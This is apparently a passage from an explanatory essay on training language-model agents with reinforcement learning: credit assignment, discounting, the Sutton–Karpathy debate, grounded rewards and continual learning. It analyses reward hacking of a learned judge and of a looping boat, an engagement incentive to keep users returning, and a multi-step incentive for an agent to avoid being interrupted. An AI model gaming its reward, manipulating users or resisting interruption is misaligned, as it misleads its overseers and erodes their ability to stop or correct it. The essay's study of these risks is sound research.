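| Program works | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Program still fails | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |

Running the test gets an average credit of 0.2 under both methods. But under the simple method, one episode in ten makes the model less likely to run the test, even though running it was right. With hundreds of actions, such errors take many more episodes to average out.

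In *Richard Sutton*, an interview published in September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton how an agent could learn to build a company when the payoff comes ten years later. Sutton described the second method, *temporal difference learning*, using chess as an example. He said that taking a piece raises the player's estimate of winning, and that this rise immediately reinforces the move. He thought progress towards a successful company could reinforce earlier steps in the same way.

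Karpathy found this answer unconvincing. In an interview the following month (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*), he said the simple method amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". If three of a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem succeed, training reinforces every token in those three, including the wrong turns. He doubts that people learn this way, because someone who has solved a problem reviews which parts went well. The weakness is old; the robot's policy gradient also reinforced the bad moves in its good episodes.

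Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLHF on single answers worked better when it relied little on value estimates. That result may not extend to agents. An error message can abruptly change an agent's chance of success, and a good value estimate would reflect that change immediately.

Developers can also reward progress directly, for example when one more test passes. Where no program can check a half-finished solution, they may use another language model to judge it. Karpathy described a training run in which the scores from such a judge suddenly became perfect because it rated solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh" as certainly correct. Using a learned judge for intermediate steps can therefore introduce the weakness of RLHF's reward model into a long task, even when the final check is exact.

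Lambert has suggested that discounting may also matter again in multi-step training, although RLHF programs usually set the discount factor γ to 1. In the repair example, editing at once is worth 0.5 and testing first is worth 0.9γ, so testing first is better if γ is above about 0.56. A lower γ puts more weight on finishing early, as a user waiting for a repair may well do.

The designer would also have to decide whether a time step is a tool call or a token. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per tool call, the first of 20 calls receives about 83% of the final reward. If the model writes 500 tokens for each call and the same γ applies to every token, the first token receives almost none of it.

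### Silver and Sutton on human judgement

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement-learning textbook, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that language-model training left out too much of reinforcement learning. They think models will soon have little left to learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, and they want agents to learn from a continuous stream of their own actions and observations. A health assistant, for example, might follow a user's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice, whereas a chat model typically aims only at the current answer and carries little over to the next conversation.

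"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) objects to human-preference rewards because raters judge an action before anybody has seen its consequences, which the paper calls "human prejudgement". An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it is prejudging it. Someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted provides a *grounded* reward, meaning a signal that comes from the consequences of the action. Human feedback can therefore be grounded if people give it after seeing the consequences.

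How much this matters depends on the task. A joke is meant to make people laugh, so a rater's laugh is the intended outcome. But when a rater approves an explanation of the Moon's phases, nobody has checked whether a reader would understand the phases afterwards. With medical advice, the outcome may come years after the approval.

Silver and Sutton also claim that prejudgement puts a ceiling on performance, because an agent can't discover a strategy that raters fail to appreciate. This is plausible, but the ceiling is higher than "existing human knowledge", the limit they give elsewhere in the essay. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, just as they could teach a simulated robot to do backflips by comparing video clips. RLHF should therefore be able to reach answers that raters recognise as good but that none of them could produce.

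Grounded rewards can also be faulty. The boat that circled in the lagoon had a reward from its environment too. Silver and Sutton list profit, visits and likes among the signals that could serve as rewards. An agent that learned from visits over several months would have an incentive to keep the user coming back, which standard RLHF doesn't provide. Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network should combine such signals according to the user's goal, and that feedback on the user's satisfaction should correct the network over time. The network would be another learned reward, but it would have access to the consequences of the agent's actions and would keep being updated. They expect that people could often correct a bad reward step by step, but they don't guarantee it.

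Their account of what RLHF omitted is broadly right. Strong prior knowledge from human text reduced the need for exploration, and short episodes gave the model little reason to predict how the world would respond. The one exception is their claim that RLHF avoided the need for value functions by using human judgements instead, but InstructGPT's PPO training did learn a value estimate.

### Whether a language model has a goal

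In his interview with Patel, Sutton said that large language models have no goal. When Patel suggested next-token prediction as one, Sutton replied that predicting tokens doesn't influence them, so it can't be a goal about the world. He also argued that a model gets no feedback in ordinary use on whether it said the right thing. He didn't think its training could count as prior knowledge without a standard of rightness, because there was nothing for that knowledge to be about.

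Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that the model won't change if the user then says something else. For him, a prediction has to be something the system corrects when it turns out wrong.

These arguments describe pretraining much better than RLHF. Sutton said that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". By that definition, RLHF does provide a right thing to say, which is whatever the reward model scores highly. To exclude RLHF, he would need the separate objection from his essay with Silver, that the reward isn't grounded. His definition is also about the training problem, so it doesn't settle whether the trained model pursues reward.

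When Patel brought up models that solve Olympiad mathematics problems, Sutton granted that they can have the goal of finding a proof. He distinguished mathematics from the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions by observing them. The coding agent falls between the two. It receives real error messages and can act on them, but its environment is a small collection of files that somebody else prepared.

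Sutton saw no reason in principle why an agent couldn't begin with human knowledge and then learn from experience. But he objected, based on history, that researchers who start that way become attached to the human knowledge, and that methods relying on experience and computation eventually overtake theirs.

In the post *Animals vs Ghosts* (1 October 2025), Karpathy accepted much of this. He agreed that no existing algorithm can be released into the world to learn everything from experience. People wrote the pretraining text and selected the fine-tuning examples, and engineers still choose the mixture of reinforcement-learning environments.

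Karpathy doubted that an algorithm could learn to act in the real world from scratch. AlphaZero learned Go without human games, but Go is a small, closed world compared with reality. Animals don't start from scratch either, because evolution gives them a starting point. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained policy would. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute that makes later reinforcement learning possible. He likens the resulting model to a ghost, an imperfect replica of the people who wrote its training text, though he thinks further training may make it more like an animal.

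Patel later pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to provide a way of learning more than it provides knowledge. Karpathy agreed that the genome must compress a great deal. He replied that pretraining stores facts but also builds the internal machinery that lets a model learn from examples in its context. He added that models might do better with fewer of the facts.

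Karpathy's experience supports the practical part of his case. In OpenAI's early years he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It had no language model to start from, and random clicking hardly ever earned a reward. Developers now train such agents on top of language models. As with single answers, pretraining makes the first successes likely enough to reinforce, though here the agent has to explore over many steps. Karpathy's experience doesn't refute Sutton's forecast that a method without human data will eventually do better, which only a working example could settle.

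### How developers train current models

The reasoning models of early 2025 learned mostly from single answers to mathematics and coding problems. In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes a quick move from there to tool use. GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model from July 2025, combined reinforcement learning for agent tasks, reasoning and general chat. DeepSeek V3.2, from December, built private reasoning into tool use. Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking, released in April 2026, is tuned for long tasks with many rounds of tool use, and the GLM and Kimi models of the same month are designed for longer autonomous work.

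Developers still use RLHF in this training, though not always as a separate stage. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, went through SFT, RLVR in several environments, and RLHF. Lambert writes that other developers mix automatic checks with written scoring guides and other rewards, so the clean distinction between RLHF and RLVR is useful for teaching but rare in practice. His examples are mainly open models, and companies that keep their training methods secret may do something different.

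Longer tasks have changed some details of training. Lambert reports that developers had often dropped the KL penalty for single mathematics answers but are bringing it back for long agentic runs, such as Cursor's Composer 2, because it keeps training stable. Generating episodes has also become the slowest part of training. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open reasoning model, generating episodes took 5 to 14 times as much computation as the updates. Many developers therefore let the model keep generating during updates, so some episodes come from a slightly older version and training is only approximately on-policy. Lambert leaves open whether agentic training will need fundamentally different recipes.

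Multi-step training brings back some incentives that one-step RLHF lacks. A coding agent that is rewarded only for a finished repair gets no reward if someone stops it halfway. If training included interruptions that the agent could avoid, the updates would reinforce avoiding them. This incentive ends with the episode, so it is weaker than in the power-seeking theorem, where the agent optimizes reward over an endless future. It comes from the length of the task and the timing of the reward, so it would arise equally with a learned reward or an automatic one.

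For the same reason, an agent's behaviour after mixed training is weak evidence of what RLHF alone does. Comparing checkpoints from before and after each stage would help locate the cause, but few developers release them. They are available for Olmo 3, although its preference stage used DPO.

### Learning after release

In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that "the weights never change" while language-model assistants talk to people. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, so he has a stake in the contrast. Karpathy, who has no such stake, also told Patel in October 2025 that current agents lack continual learning and that you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it.

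Sutton and Javed argue for continual learning on the grounds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so what an agent learned beforehand only roughly approximates the part of the world it ends up in. For example, no training set contains a particular client's preferences or a particular office's habits. Developers release new versions every few months, such as Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April, but what a model encounters between releases can change its weights only if the developer collects it and trains on it.

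Models do adapt without changing their weights. A coding agent that reads an error message and tries another file has learned something about the program, and it can save notes in a file to read in its next session. Karpathy counts both as learning during use. Silver and Sutton imply the same in an essay where a footnote defines a reinforcement-learning algorithm as one that adapts through experience by any means, including in its context. The slot-machine network that gwern described also adapted with its weights frozen. A tool-using model resembles that network more than a model in standard RLHF does, because it reads test results as text, and those results may be nearly the same as its reward.

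Like language models, most classical agents that researchers have built run with fixed weights after training. The CoinRun agents kept running past the coin because nobody trained them further after moving it. RLHF also allows developers to keep training a language model after release. They could collect comparisons from users and update both the reward model and the language model, much as researchers did during training in the 2017 experiments.
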